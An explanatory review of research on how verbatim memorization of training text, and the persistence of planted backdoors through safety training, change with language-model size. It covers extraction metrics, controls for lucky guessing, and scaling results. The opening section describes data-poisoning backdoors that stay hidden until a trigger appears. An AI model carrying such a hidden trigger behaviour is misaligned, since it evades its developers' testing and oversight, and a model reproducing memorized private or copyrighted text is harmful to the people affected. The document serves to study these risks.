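# How verbatim memorization and backdoor persistence change with the size of language models

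## The two claims and the background they need

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its size is its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. Published models range from tens of millions of parameters to about a trillion. Much of the research on these models is about what changes as they get larger, and usually some ability improves. Two less welcome claims, which people often make together, are that larger models memorize more of their training text verbatim and that backdoors in them are more persistent.

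The memorization claim is that when two models are trained on the same text, the one with more parameters can reproduce a greater share of it word for word. The second claim is about backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The persistence claim is that a larger model keeps more of a backdoor than a smaller one after ordinary safety training by a developer who doesn't know the backdoor is there. Neither claim implies the other. For example, a model could reproduce much of its training text and still lose a backdoor after a little further training.

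Memorization matters because training text contains private details and other people's property. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) object to it on privacy and quality grounds, since the text models memorize most easily is often repetitive junk. Copyright has since become the more public concern. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that people can extract long passages of copyrighted books from commercial models. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because two of its models had memorized song lyrics. According to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, the court counted the parameters as a copy. The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* reports that a Munich court also ruled against the music generator Suno on similar grounds. If higher courts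 agree, a model that memorizes more is a bigger legal liability even if nobody extracts the text.

Backdoors are a concern because models learn from web pages, which anyone can write. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes the threat as malicious documents that an attacker slips into the training data. A backdoor is worse than an ordinary flaw because tests without the trigger will not reveal it, even if a developer tries thousands of normal prompts. The developer can then only hope that later training removes the backdoor by accident, which becomes less likely as models grow if the persistence claim is right.

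### How developers train a model

Models read and write tokens. A token is a word or part of a word (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*), and in English it averages about three quarters of a word. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a real text, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Error is usually measured by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. Perfect recall of a training passage gives the lowest possible loss on that passage, so the training objective rewards memorization whether or not the developer wants it.

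The training text comes mostly from the web. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists public internet text, other public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models, all of which the company filtered and deduplicated. Most developers disclose little more than this. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception, and its *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole pipeline. The institute trained its models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and question answering, and then on another 50 or 100 billion to prepare them for long documents. These stages produce a base model, which continues text fluently but is not yet an assistant.

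Post-training teaches the base model to answer requests. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example requests paired with good answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one of which a judge preferred. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and receives rewards for good ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes rewards based on human feedback from rewards that a program can check, such as whether a sum is right. The safety training referred to in the persistence claim happens in these stages.

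Post-training is short compared with pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, pretraining in all its phases took about 47 days and post-training about 9. The imbalance was greater in an older OpenAI model, where, by Türkoğlu's figures, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining. So safety training briefly adjusts parameters that a much longer process has already set. That makes it at least plausible that something planted early could survive, though it gives no reason to expect larger models to differ from smaller ones.

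The last piece of background is how a trained model produces text. At each position it gives a probability for every token, and a separate rule picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. (A setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the favourite, and at zero the output is deterministic again.)

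The choice between greedy decoding and sampling can greatly affect measurements of memorization. Suppose a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time, while sampling gets all 50 tokens right with probability 0.9⁵⁰, which is about 0.5%, or once in 200 attempts. Sampling can also reproduce passages that greedy decoding misses. If the correct token at a single position has probability 0.4 and another token has 0.5, greedy decoding never produces the passage, but repeated sampling eventually will.

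### Size, data and compute

"Scale" is a slippery word in this field. It can mean the number of parameters (N), the number of tokens that the model reads in training (D), or the compute (C), which is the total arithmetic that training takes. The three go together according to a standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, call a model "larger" if it had more training compute, whether from more parameters or more data. That definition is reasonable for their purposes, but it would make the memorization and persistence claims unclear, because those are about the number of parameters.

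For a given compute budget, a developer can have a big model that reads little or a small model that reads a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best split. One of their methods was to fit the final loss with a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the added loss from having too few parameters, and the term with D is the added loss from training on too little text. Minimizing L with the compute budget C = 6ND held fixed makes the best N proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D proportional to C^(α/(α+β)). The paper's three methods gave exponents between 0.46 and 0.54. Since both exponents are close to one half, doubling the parameters should go with roughly doubling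 the training tokens.

Their estimates put the right amount of text at 20.2 billion tokens for a model of 1 billion parameters and 205 billion tokens for one of 10 billion. This gives a rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, known as the Chinchilla rule after the 70-billion-parameter model the team built to test it. A developer who follows the rule trains a model ten times larger on ten times as much text, which takes a hundred times the compute.

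Twenty tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) reports that the loss of small models barely changes between 20 and 40 tokens per parameter. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) puts the best ratio at 10 to 12 on other datasets. The best ratio may not be constant, since *Skaling* (2026) finds that it falls as compute grows.

Developers don't stick to this rule either. Before 2022, most of the largest models were trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of size. Today developers use far more tokens than the rule prescribes, especially for small models, which cost less to run after training. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) compiled figures for 257 base models. The median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for models below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 for those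 between 10 and 100 billion. At sizes of 0.5, 5 and 50 billion parameters, those ratios would come to roughly 3.4, 5.2 and 10.5 trillion tokens. So larger models tend to be trained on more data, but the amount of data grows much more slowly than model size. Within one family it may not grow at all. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* lists 2 trillion tokens for both the 7-billion and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

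### What a comparison across sizes can show

A researcher comparing a small model with a large one therefore has to decide how much data to train each on. One option is to use the same data for both. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes on the same text in the same order. A second option is to increase the data with model size, as the Chinchilla rule recommends. *Cerebras-GPT* did this with the same dataset as Pythia, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* did so with models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A third option is to fix the compute, in which case the larger model trains on less data. Hoffmann and colleagues did this when they compared Chinchilla with an older model, Gopher.

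| What stays fixed | Example | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Biderman and colleagues | 70 million parameters, 300 billion tokens | 12 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens |
| Tokens per parameter | Hoffmann and colleagues, estimates | 1 billion parameters, 20.2 billion tokens | 10 billion parameters, 205 billion tokens |
| Compute | Hoffmann and colleagues, Chinchilla and Gopher | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens |

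Comparing models trained on the same data shows the effect of extra parameters, which is what both claims are about. Comparing models whose training data grow with their size shows something closer to what we should expect from the next, larger model if its developer follows the rule. The second comparison may be more urgent for security, but the two can give different results. Suppose that a 1-billion-parameter model can reproduce 1% of its 20 billion training tokens, and a 10-billion-parameter model 0.5% of its 205 billion. The larger model then memorizes about five times as much text in total but half as large a share. Similarly, if the number of planted documents stays the same while the training data grow tenfold, their share of the data falls to a tenth of what it was.

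If every model in a study is trained on exactly 20 tokens per parameter, then D = 20N, and curve-fitting cannot determine whether a change comes from the parameters, the data, or both. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) makes this point about research on loss. Of the 24 published study designs it examined, 13 failed its test for enough variety in the tokens-per-parameter ratio.

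A clean trend may not continue in larger models. McKenzie and colleagues use the term inverse scaling for tasks on which models do worse as their training loss improves. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a phrase that begins like a famous quotation but ends differently, and larger models are more likely to complete the original quotation instead. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested still larger models on the same eleven tasks, and performance kept falling on only four. Scaling is U-shaped when performance falls and then recovers as models grow. (Inverted-U scaling is the opposite, a rise followed by a fall.) If we count leaked text and surviving backdoors as failures, both claims predict inverse scaling, so a trend measured up to 10 billion parameters is weak evidence about a model with 500 billion.

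Showing that a behaviour strengthens with size requires, first, models of several sizes from a single family. Two sizes give only one difference, which might be due to chance and reveals little about the shape of the curve. Models from separate families differ in architecture, training text and tokens per parameter all at once, which is why McKenzie and colleagues warn that comparisons between families can mislead. The models should also be trained on the same data. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, notes that larger models are typically trained on more data, which may include more of the test questions.

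Finally, the measure must be able to change with model size. If a backdoor works on 99% of triggered inputs at every size, both before and after safety training, the experiment cannot show a trend even if there is one. The same is true if the rate is near zero at every size. Ettinger and colleagues had this problem when measuring ordinary abilities. Their small test models scored no better than chance on some tasks, so they had to devise more sensitive measures. Exact reproduction of text is especially prone to the problem because one wrong token makes the whole passage a failure. If the 50-token passage discussed earlier is sampled and each correct token has a probability of 0.8, the whole passage comes out about once in 70,000 attempts. At 0.95 it comes out 8% of the time, and at 0.99 about 60%. A researcher who saw only those success rates might conclude that memorization had appeared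 suddenly at some size, when the underlying probabilities had been rising gradually.

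## What counts as verbatim memorization

A model has memorized a passage verbatim if it can reproduce the passage exactly because the passage was in its training data. Anyone with the training text can check whether an output matches it, but the cause of a match is harder to establish, since the model could also have guessed the text correctly. A model can also have memorized a passage that it almost never outputs. Researchers use several measures to deal with these problems, and the choice of measure can change which text counts as memorized, and even which of two models memorizes more.

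### Completing a training passage

The usual definition comes from Carlini and colleagues. A string is extractable with k tokens of context if the model produces it by greedy decoding when given the k tokens that preceded it in the training data. For example, if the training data contain the sentence "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable with four words of context. In their experiments, the strings were 50 tokens long, or about 127 characters on average.

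The measured rate of memorization depends heavily on prompt length. On a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated text, a 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. Some memorized text appears only when the prompt is long enough, which Carlini and colleagues call the discoverability phenomenon. A memorization rate therefore means little without the prompt length.

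*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) tested the Pythia models with 32 tokens of prompt and 32 of continuation. It covered only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token training sequence, because running all the training text through a model would take about a third as much compute as training it. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) later applied the 32-token test to 20 models from six families.

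Biderman and colleagues also gave partial credit through a memorization score, which is the share of continuation tokens that match the original at the same position. In one of their invented examples, the original describes a patient as "Jane Doe and she lives in the United States", and the model writes "John Doe and he lives in the United Kingdom". This scores 0.7, although every personal detail is wrong. Conversely, a single extra word can give a nearly identical continuation a low score, because it shifts all the later words out of position. Chen and colleagues found that intermediate scores are uncommon in practice. Most passages score low, with a sharp spike at complete matches.

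### The chance of producing a passage

Greedy decoding can fail to reproduce a passage because of a single token. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, found an example in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. The correct token was always the most probable one for the first 36 tokens of a 50-token passage, but only the second most probable at the next position. Greedy decoding therefore chose the wrong token there and never returned to the passage. With sampling, the model produces the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

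Their alternative is to calculate the probability of the passage directly. If q is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token in turn, the chance of seeing the passage at least once in n samples is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Hayes and colleagues call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n samples produce it at least once with probability p or more. If each sample has probability q = 0.01 of producing the passage, 100 samples produce it at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Raising that to 95% takes about 300 samples. A tester can compute q from one pass of the model through the passage, without sampling.

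Greedy decoding can underestimate or overestimate how much training text a user could extract. On Enron emails from the training data, it extracted 1.3% of passages from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, while unlimited sampling would extract up to 9.04%. But a user who samples only a few times would extract less than 1.3%. If we count only passages with at least an even chance of appearing in the samples, it takes more than 17 samples per prompt to match the greedy rate. The extraction method can also change how models rank. Greedy decoding extracted more from Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model than from the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, but probabilistic extraction reversed their order.

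Any exact-match test also magnifies small gains in prediction. In the earlier example of a 50-token passage, raising the probability of each correct token from 0.95 to 0.99 made the whole passage about eight times as likely to appear. This matters for comparisons across model sizes because larger models usually predict all text a little better.

Exact matching also misses near copies that any reader would call the same text. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) allowed up to five token edits in a 50-token passage, and counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least a 0.001 chance of producing it or a near copy. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because an exact copy needs an average probability of about 0.87 per token to reach it. The table gives their results for the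 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on Wikipedia passages from its training data.

| Method | Exact copy | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The same model on the same text has a memorization rate of 0.61% or 2.57%, depending on whether the definition counts near copies. Near copies often differ only trivially from the original. In one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, a near copy that differed by a space after a dash had probability 0.777, yet the probability of the exact passage was below the threshold for memorization.

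### Memorization or good guessing

When we count matches more leniently, it becomes more important to know how many would occur without memorization. One check is to give the same prompts to a model that never trained on the text. Carlini and colleagues used GPT-2, an older model family trained on a different collection of web pages. GPT-2 completed about 6% of their test passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size that had trained on them completed 40%. Good guessing therefore can't explain most of GPT-Neo's completions.

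The 6% probably includes some memorized text as well as guesses. Some of the text was predictable, such as a list of prices rising in regular steps. But GPT-2 also completed a passage from Eisenhower's speech about the military-industrial complex, probably because the speech was in its own training data too. That makes guessing look more successful than it is. However, GPT-2 trained on much less text than GPT-Neo and may be worse at guessing, which would have the opposite effect.

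A cleaner control is to test the same model on text it never trained on. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data with 5,000 from articles dated after its training ended. When asked for only 10 tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones. It could therefore match about 24% of the apparent memorization on text it had never seen. At 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the second figure came from a single match whose text turned out to be in the training data. Fifty tokens is therefore long enough to rule out most lucky guesses, unlike ten.

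The same control can expose a bad extraction method. An earlier group had searched for an artificial prompt that would make a model output a target sentence, and counted the sentence as memorized if the prompt was shorter than the sentence. Such a prompt exists for Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues also found one that makes Llama 2 output a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model was trained. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but this method can't show that it did.

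In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) looked for lucky guesses without using unseen text, by comparing the probability of a continuation after its real prompt with its average probability after 5,000 random ones. If "John Doe" is fairly likely after almost any prompt, producing it after "The murder was committed by" is poor evidence that the model has memorized a particular document. In the largest models they tested, 55% to 90% of the passages that ordinary extraction would count as memorized failed this test. The upper end comes from names only four tokens long, for which we should expect many lucky guesses. The results also depend on a cut-off that they chose by judgement for each model, using text known to be easy to predict.

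### Measures that remove common knowledge

Counterfactual memorization goes back to the word "because" and asks what would have happened if the document had not been in the training data. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it as a difference:

memorization of x = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

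Accuracy is the share of a document's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. They trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so that every document was in some models' training data and not in others'. A news item in capital letters scored 0.65. Formulaic reports about stock options, which had many near-duplicates, scored below 0.04. Among documents with near-duplicates, those with more of them tended to score lower (correlation −0.39), whereas with extraction, more copies mean more memorization. This method is the most direct test of cause, but training hundreds of large models is far too expensive. Tiwari and colleagues offer their measure as a cheap substitute, and in a small test on 50 passages the two measures had a correlation of 0.71.

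Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorization in bits. A model that predicts a passage well can be used to compress it, and the compressed length in bits is −log₂ of the probability the model gives the passage. Their "unintended memorization" is the number of bits the trained model saves beyond what a reference model could save. The reference model, which is larger and trained on much broader data, represents general knowledge of language and the world. In their example, a training document states the value of 2¹⁰⁰, but a model might output all 31 digits because it can multiply, and that shouldn't count as memorization.

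Suppose a reference model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.5, so it needs 50 bits to encode the passage. A trained model that gives each token a probability of 0.95 needs 3.7 bits, so it has memorized about 46 bits. If the probability per token rises to 0.99, the memorized amount rises to about 49 bits, while the chance of sampling the exact passage increases eightfold. Memorization measured in bits is therefore much less prone to sudden jumps, which makes it useful for measuring capacity, the total amount a model can store.

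Morris and colleagues argue that extraction is neither necessary nor sufficient for memorization. Few would dispute that it is unnecessary, since a model might store every other word of a passage and never output the whole. The claim that it is insufficient is more contentious. Morris and colleagues point out that models can output text that was never in their training data, and Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that some of that supposedly new text had near copies there. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues also argue more broadly that a single match proves little, but that a probability far above anything the model gives to comparable unseen text is good evidence of memorization. This seems right, provided that the unseen text is comparable. The Sherlock Holmes stories have no ideal control, because there can be no new ones by Arthur Conan Doyle to compare them with.

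### Hard cases

Plain extraction can count predictable text as memorized, and number sequences are the clearest case. Carlini and colleagues found that their largest model could complete a piece of code that occurred only twice in the training data. The code was a list of numbered names, in which "groupby4" items were followed by "groupby5" items, so a reader could continue it without having seen it before. A control model, a counterfactual test and a good reference model should all discount such a passage.

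Models of every size in the study could complete standard software licence text. Nobody could guess that wording without having seen it, so the models have memorized it in the ordinary sense. But its counterfactual score would be close to zero, because removing one copy leaves thousands of others. It would also have few bits of unintended memorization, because the reference model was trained on the licence too. The same is true of famous quotations and of popular song lyrics that appear on many websites. Measures that exclude common knowledge may therefore exclude some of the text that copyright holders care about most.

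Exact matching can miss memorized text when a model's output differs slightly from the training passage. One licence passage occurred 5,526 times in the training data, but the largest model failed the test on it because it put the slashes that mark comment lines in slightly different places. Another training passage contained the typo "United Kingdo". The smallest model reproduced the typo and passed, while the two largest corrected it to "Kingdom" and failed. Some passages begin identically and then diverge, so a model can recite one when the tester expects another. For passages repeated 100 times, 15.8% of outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% occurred somewhere in the training data.

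Extraction is the closest fit for the claim about model size, because that claim concerns how much text a model can reproduce, regardless of how many copies it saw in training. Extraction tests need long passages and a control for guessing. Counterfactual memorization is better suited to a privacy question about a detail that occurs in only one document.

### What a tester can find and what an outsider can extract

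All the extraction tests so far assume that the tester can write prompts from the training data, which an outsider usually doesn't have. Carlini and colleagues cite an earlier attack that found only 600 memorized examples in GPT-2, out of 40 gigabytes of training text. By prompting with training data, they showed that a later model, GPT-J, had memorized at least 1% of its much larger dataset. Most of this gap is probably due to the method, and the rest to differences between the models.

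Testers can estimate how much training data an outsider could extract by generating a large amount of text and searching it for training passages. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) does this for two models, counting the distinct 50-token training passages in their output. Counting distinct passages matters because a model may output the same few repeatedly. The count depends on how much text the tester generates, so a small test can badly underestimate the total.

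The gap between what a model has memorized and what someone can extract can be large, even with the right prompts. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues measured how much of *The Da Vinci Code* the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had memorized, using a later novel by the same author as the control. No 50-token passage of the later novel's own prose had a probability above about 10⁻²¹. Passages above that level covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, which is good evidence that the model had stored something about them. But a passage with probability 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ samples to appear, which at a thousand samples a second is nearly seven times the age of the universe.

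They therefore propose calling a passage extractably memorized only if it beats the control and is almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts. With 100,000 attempts per prompt, the share of the novel that qualifies falls to 12.3%. Even this figure assumes that the user can type in the 50 tokens that precede the passage in the book. A model can evidently memorize most of a novel even when an ordinary user has little chance of extracting it.

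### Doubts about the 32-token test

Much of the evidence about model size comes from the Pythia models and the strict 32-token test. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, retested samples from the public list of passages that Pythia models had memorized, and between 10% and 20% of the passages failed. The likely cause is tiny numerical differences between computers and software. When two tokens are almost equally probable, such a difference can change which one greedy decoding picks, and a single changed token makes the whole passage fail. Eichin and colleagues therefore question whether such a strict test robustly defines memorization. However, the failures occurred across model sizes, so they cast more doubt on the exact rates than on the direction of a trend.

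The strict test also detects memorization late. Early in training, Eichin and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model could already predict more than 80% of the tokens in passages it would eventually memorize, but many of those passages still failed the test.

The test also counts text that a model can produce by continuing a predictable pattern. Chen and colleagues found that 74% of the passages memorized by the largest Pythia model were code or similarly structured text, and under 9% were ordinary prose. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) divides memorization into recitation of frequently repeated text, reconstruction of predictable patterns, and recollection of rare text. Only recollection resembles the leak of a private document. Eichin and colleagues therefore excluded code and repeating patterns, and set the boundary between recitation and recollection at five copies. A single 32-token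 extraction rate combines all three categories, so it can rise with model size because larger models recall more rare documents or because they are better at continuing patterns.

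## How verbatim memorization changes with model size

Before 2022, the evidence that larger models memorize more was thin. It came largely from a study of GPT-2 that compared how many of fewer than 30 web addresses each size of the model could reproduce. Carlini and colleagues then used about a million generated passages and found that the share of extractable text rises steadily with model size. Later work found the same trend in nearly every model family tested, including in some experiments that varied only the number of parameters. The steepness of the rise is much less settled, because it depends on which text the tester samples and how strict the test is.

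### The GPT-Neo measurements

Carlini and colleagues tested the four GPT-Neo models, with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters (the largest is GPT-J). All four trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of books, web pages and code. Running the largest model on all of it would have taken more than 30 years on a single graphics processor, so they used a sample. Because a purely random sample would have contained hardly any heavily repeated text, they drew equal numbers of passages from each level of duplication, such as 1,000 that occurred 6 to 8 times and 1,000 that occurred 724 to 861 times. They collected about 50,000 passages for each length up to 500 tokens, and the model had to supply the last 50 tokens of each passage.

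Averaged over all lengths, the share of extractable passages rose by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. A straight line against the logarithm of model size fitted the results almost perfectly, with an R² of 99.8%. Going from 125 million to 6 billion parameters is a 48-fold increase, so the fit implies a rise of

19 × log₁₀(48) ≈ 32 percentage points

The 1.3-billion-parameter model completed about 40% of the passages. A line with this slope through that point gives about 21% for the smallest model and 53% for the largest, roughly 2.5 times as much.

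The fit is less impressive than its R² suggests, because it has only four points, and three of them are within a factor of five of one another in model size. The line also can't continue indefinitely, since it would reach 100% at a little under 2 trillion parameters. Biderman and colleagues point out that the training data differ slightly between the GPT-Neo models, so the experiment did not isolate size perfectly.

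The GPT-2 control described earlier mostly rules out better guessing by larger models as the explanation for the rise. Carlini and colleagues tested several sizes of GPT-2, and the larger ones did hardly any better than the smaller ones. If the rise came from larger models being better at guessing the Pile's text, GPT-2 should have improved with size too.

One passage in the sample is a list of quotations that breaks off after "A new idea is first". The largest model finishes the sentence correctly, credits it to William James and goes on to the next quotation. The 2.7-billion-parameter model starts correctly but invents a different ending and credits George Bernard Shaw. The 1.3-billion-parameter model makes up a quotation by Thomas Paine, and the smallest gets stuck repeating a phrase about being a man of principle. The two middle models write convincing quotations, so a reader without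 the original might not notice that only the largest model memorized the text.

### A random sample of the training data

Carlini and colleagues also tested 100,000 passages drawn at random from the Pile. With 950 tokens of context, the largest model completed 7% of them and the smallest 4%. Over the same 48-fold range of sizes, the share rose by less than 2 percentage points per tenfold increase. The control, again the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model, completed 2%.

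The two samples differ so much mainly because most training text occurs only once or a few times, and models of every size in this study rarely reproduced such text. The first sample deliberately left most of it out. If one passage in ten of the random sample resembled those in the first sample, and no model could complete any of the others, the 32-point rise would shrink to about 3 points, even though the models behaved identically on the repeated text. The real sample surely doesn't divide so neatly. The relative increases are closer. The largest model completed about 2.5 times as many passages as the smallest in the first sample and 1.75 times as many in the second.

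The random sample is the right one for estimating the share of its training data that a model can reproduce, and there the effect of size is modest. The first sample, where the effect is large, is a better guide to text that many websites copy, such as song lyrics or famous passages from novels. Its 19-point slope does not describe the training data as a whole.

### The same test on T5

The trend in GPT-Neo models, which predict the next token, also appears in T5, a family of models that Google trained to fill in gaps in text. The T5 models range from 77 million to 11 billion parameters, and all of them trained on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. The usual test doesn't apply to models with this training task, so Carlini and colleagues removed a random 15% of the tokens from each passage and counted the passage as memorized if the model restored all of them. For a 200-token passage,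 the model has to fill in 30 tokens using the other 170.

Larger T5 models restored more passages, but at roughly a tenth of GPT-Neo's rate or less. Among passages that occurred 100 times in the training data, the 3-billion-parameter T5 restored 3.5%, while the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo completed 53.6%. We can't tell how much of this difference comes from the training task, since the data and the test also differed. The comparison within T5 is more informative because those models were trained on the same collection.

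The T5 results also show how easily the sample can distort a trend. Passages that occurred 138 to 158 times were more likely to count as memorized than those that occurred 159 to 196 times, a difference too large to be chance. Carlini and colleagues read the passages and found that the first group consisted mainly of blank space, which is easy to fill in. They also tested OPT models of up to 66 billion parameters, in which memorization rose with size as it did in GPT-Neo but was far less common.

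### Whether small models predict what a large one will memorize

If memorization grows smoothly with size, a developer might hope to predict which passages a large model will memorize by training a small one first. Biderman and colleagues checked this by applying the 32-token test described earlier to the Pythia models, which suit the purpose because they were all trained on the same data. The largest, with 12 billion parameters, memorized 1.62% of the 146 million sequences in its training data, or about 2.4 million.

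The passages each smaller model memorized serve as a prediction of which passages the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, memorized. Precision is the share of the smaller model's memorized passages that the largest model also memorized. Recall is the share of the largest model's memorized passages that the smaller model also memorized. Both have the same numerator, so recall divided by precision is the number of passages the smaller model memorized divided by the number the largest model memorized. The last column of the table gives a memorization rate for each size, calculated from this ratio.

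| Parameters | Precision | Recall | Implied memorization rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 95.6% | 19.7% | 0.33% |
| 160 million | 94.8% | 28.9% | 0.49% |
| 410 million | 94.0% | 40.1% | 0.69% |
| 1 billion | 93.1% | 51.2% | 0.89% |
| 1.4 billion | 92.6% | 55.4% | 0.97% |
| 2.8 billion | 90.9% | 65.8% | 1.17% |
| 6.9 billion | 88.4% | 79.5% | 1.46% |
| 12 billion | – | – | 1.62% |

High precision means that a passage memorized by a small model is very likely to be memorized by a large one. The low recall is the problem for developers, who mostly want to know that a large model won't memorize a sensitive passage. The 70-million-parameter model did not memorize about four fifths of what the largest model memorized. Even the 1.4-billion-parameter model, about a ninth the size of the largest, missed nearly half. Biderman and colleagues therefore advise against treating a small model's failure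 to memorize a passage as evidence that a larger one won't memorize it.

The implied rates are good evidence that memorization increases with model size, because all eight models had the same training data. The rate rises from each model to the next larger one, and roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in parameters over the whole range. The largest model has about 170 times as many parameters as the smallest but memorizes only about five times as much text.

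When Biderman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stricter 64-token match instead of a 32-token one, the effect looked bigger, as we should expect from exact matching. By the same calculation, the largest model memorized nearly seven times as much as the smallest.

Checking the large model partway through training did not give a much better forecast. After about 16% of its training, the 12-billion-parameter model had memorized only half of the early passages that it would reproduce at the end. That share didn't pass 90% until training was about 86% complete, when stopping would save little money. Eichin and colleagues found a more promising signal in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Within the first 1% of training, the average loss on passages it would eventually memorize separated from the loss on other passages. Their sample was only 128 passages, so this is not yet a working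 method for forecasting memorization.

### Controlled experiments since 2025

The Pythia models learned from whatever text was in the Pile, so a passage that only the largest model memorized might be unusual in some other way. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by planting the text themselves. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same web text, with 100 billion tokens in some runs and 500 billion in others. They inserted book passages, invented biographies, test questions and other material into the web text, after removing any documents that matched these items. They randomly chose whether each item appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The items that appeared zero times are a fair control for guessing, because they were left out at random.

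At the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized more than the 1-billion-parameter model on every task, and its memorization became measurable at fewer copies. Both models trained on the same 500 billion tokens, so the comparison isolates the effect of size. But two sizes are too few to show how memorization changes across a range of sizes. Many of the tests also measured a weaker form of memorization than verbatim reproduction, such as whether the model gave a higher probability to the sentence it had seen than to a paraphrase.

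The number of copies that seemed necessary for memorization depended on the test. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller dataset, the loss already showed a clear difference at 4 copies, but exact reproduction showed none until 16. In both model sizes, most of these effects weakened when the same planted text was spread through the larger dataset. Increasing parameters and data together therefore has opposing effects on memorization of any given passage.

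von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, provide another matched comparison, although size was a side question for them. They trained models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters under the same conditions on about 103 billion tokens. About 5% of this was excerpts from old books, each repeated between 1 and 128 times. For each size, they trained one model in the usual left-to-right way and another partly on filling in missing middles. The smaller models memorized less under both methods.

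They could not show this with exact extraction, which was too rare in the 1-billion-parameter models to give a stable comparison. Even for the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, the chance of reproducing the next 32 tokens reached 0.1% in only about 1% of the places they tested. This is a real example of the floor problem discussed earlier. They instead used ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. The result supports the claim that larger models retain more of the text, but it is weaker evidence about word-for-word copying.

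### Comparisons across model families

The broadest recent study, published by Chen and colleagues in March 2026, covers 20 models ranging from 1 billion parameters or less to 32 billion. Within families, the memorization rate rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. This extends the trend beyond GPT-Neo and Pythia to models trained on trillions of tokens. The effect of size is harder to isolate than in Pythia, because models within some of these families were trained on different numbers of tokens.

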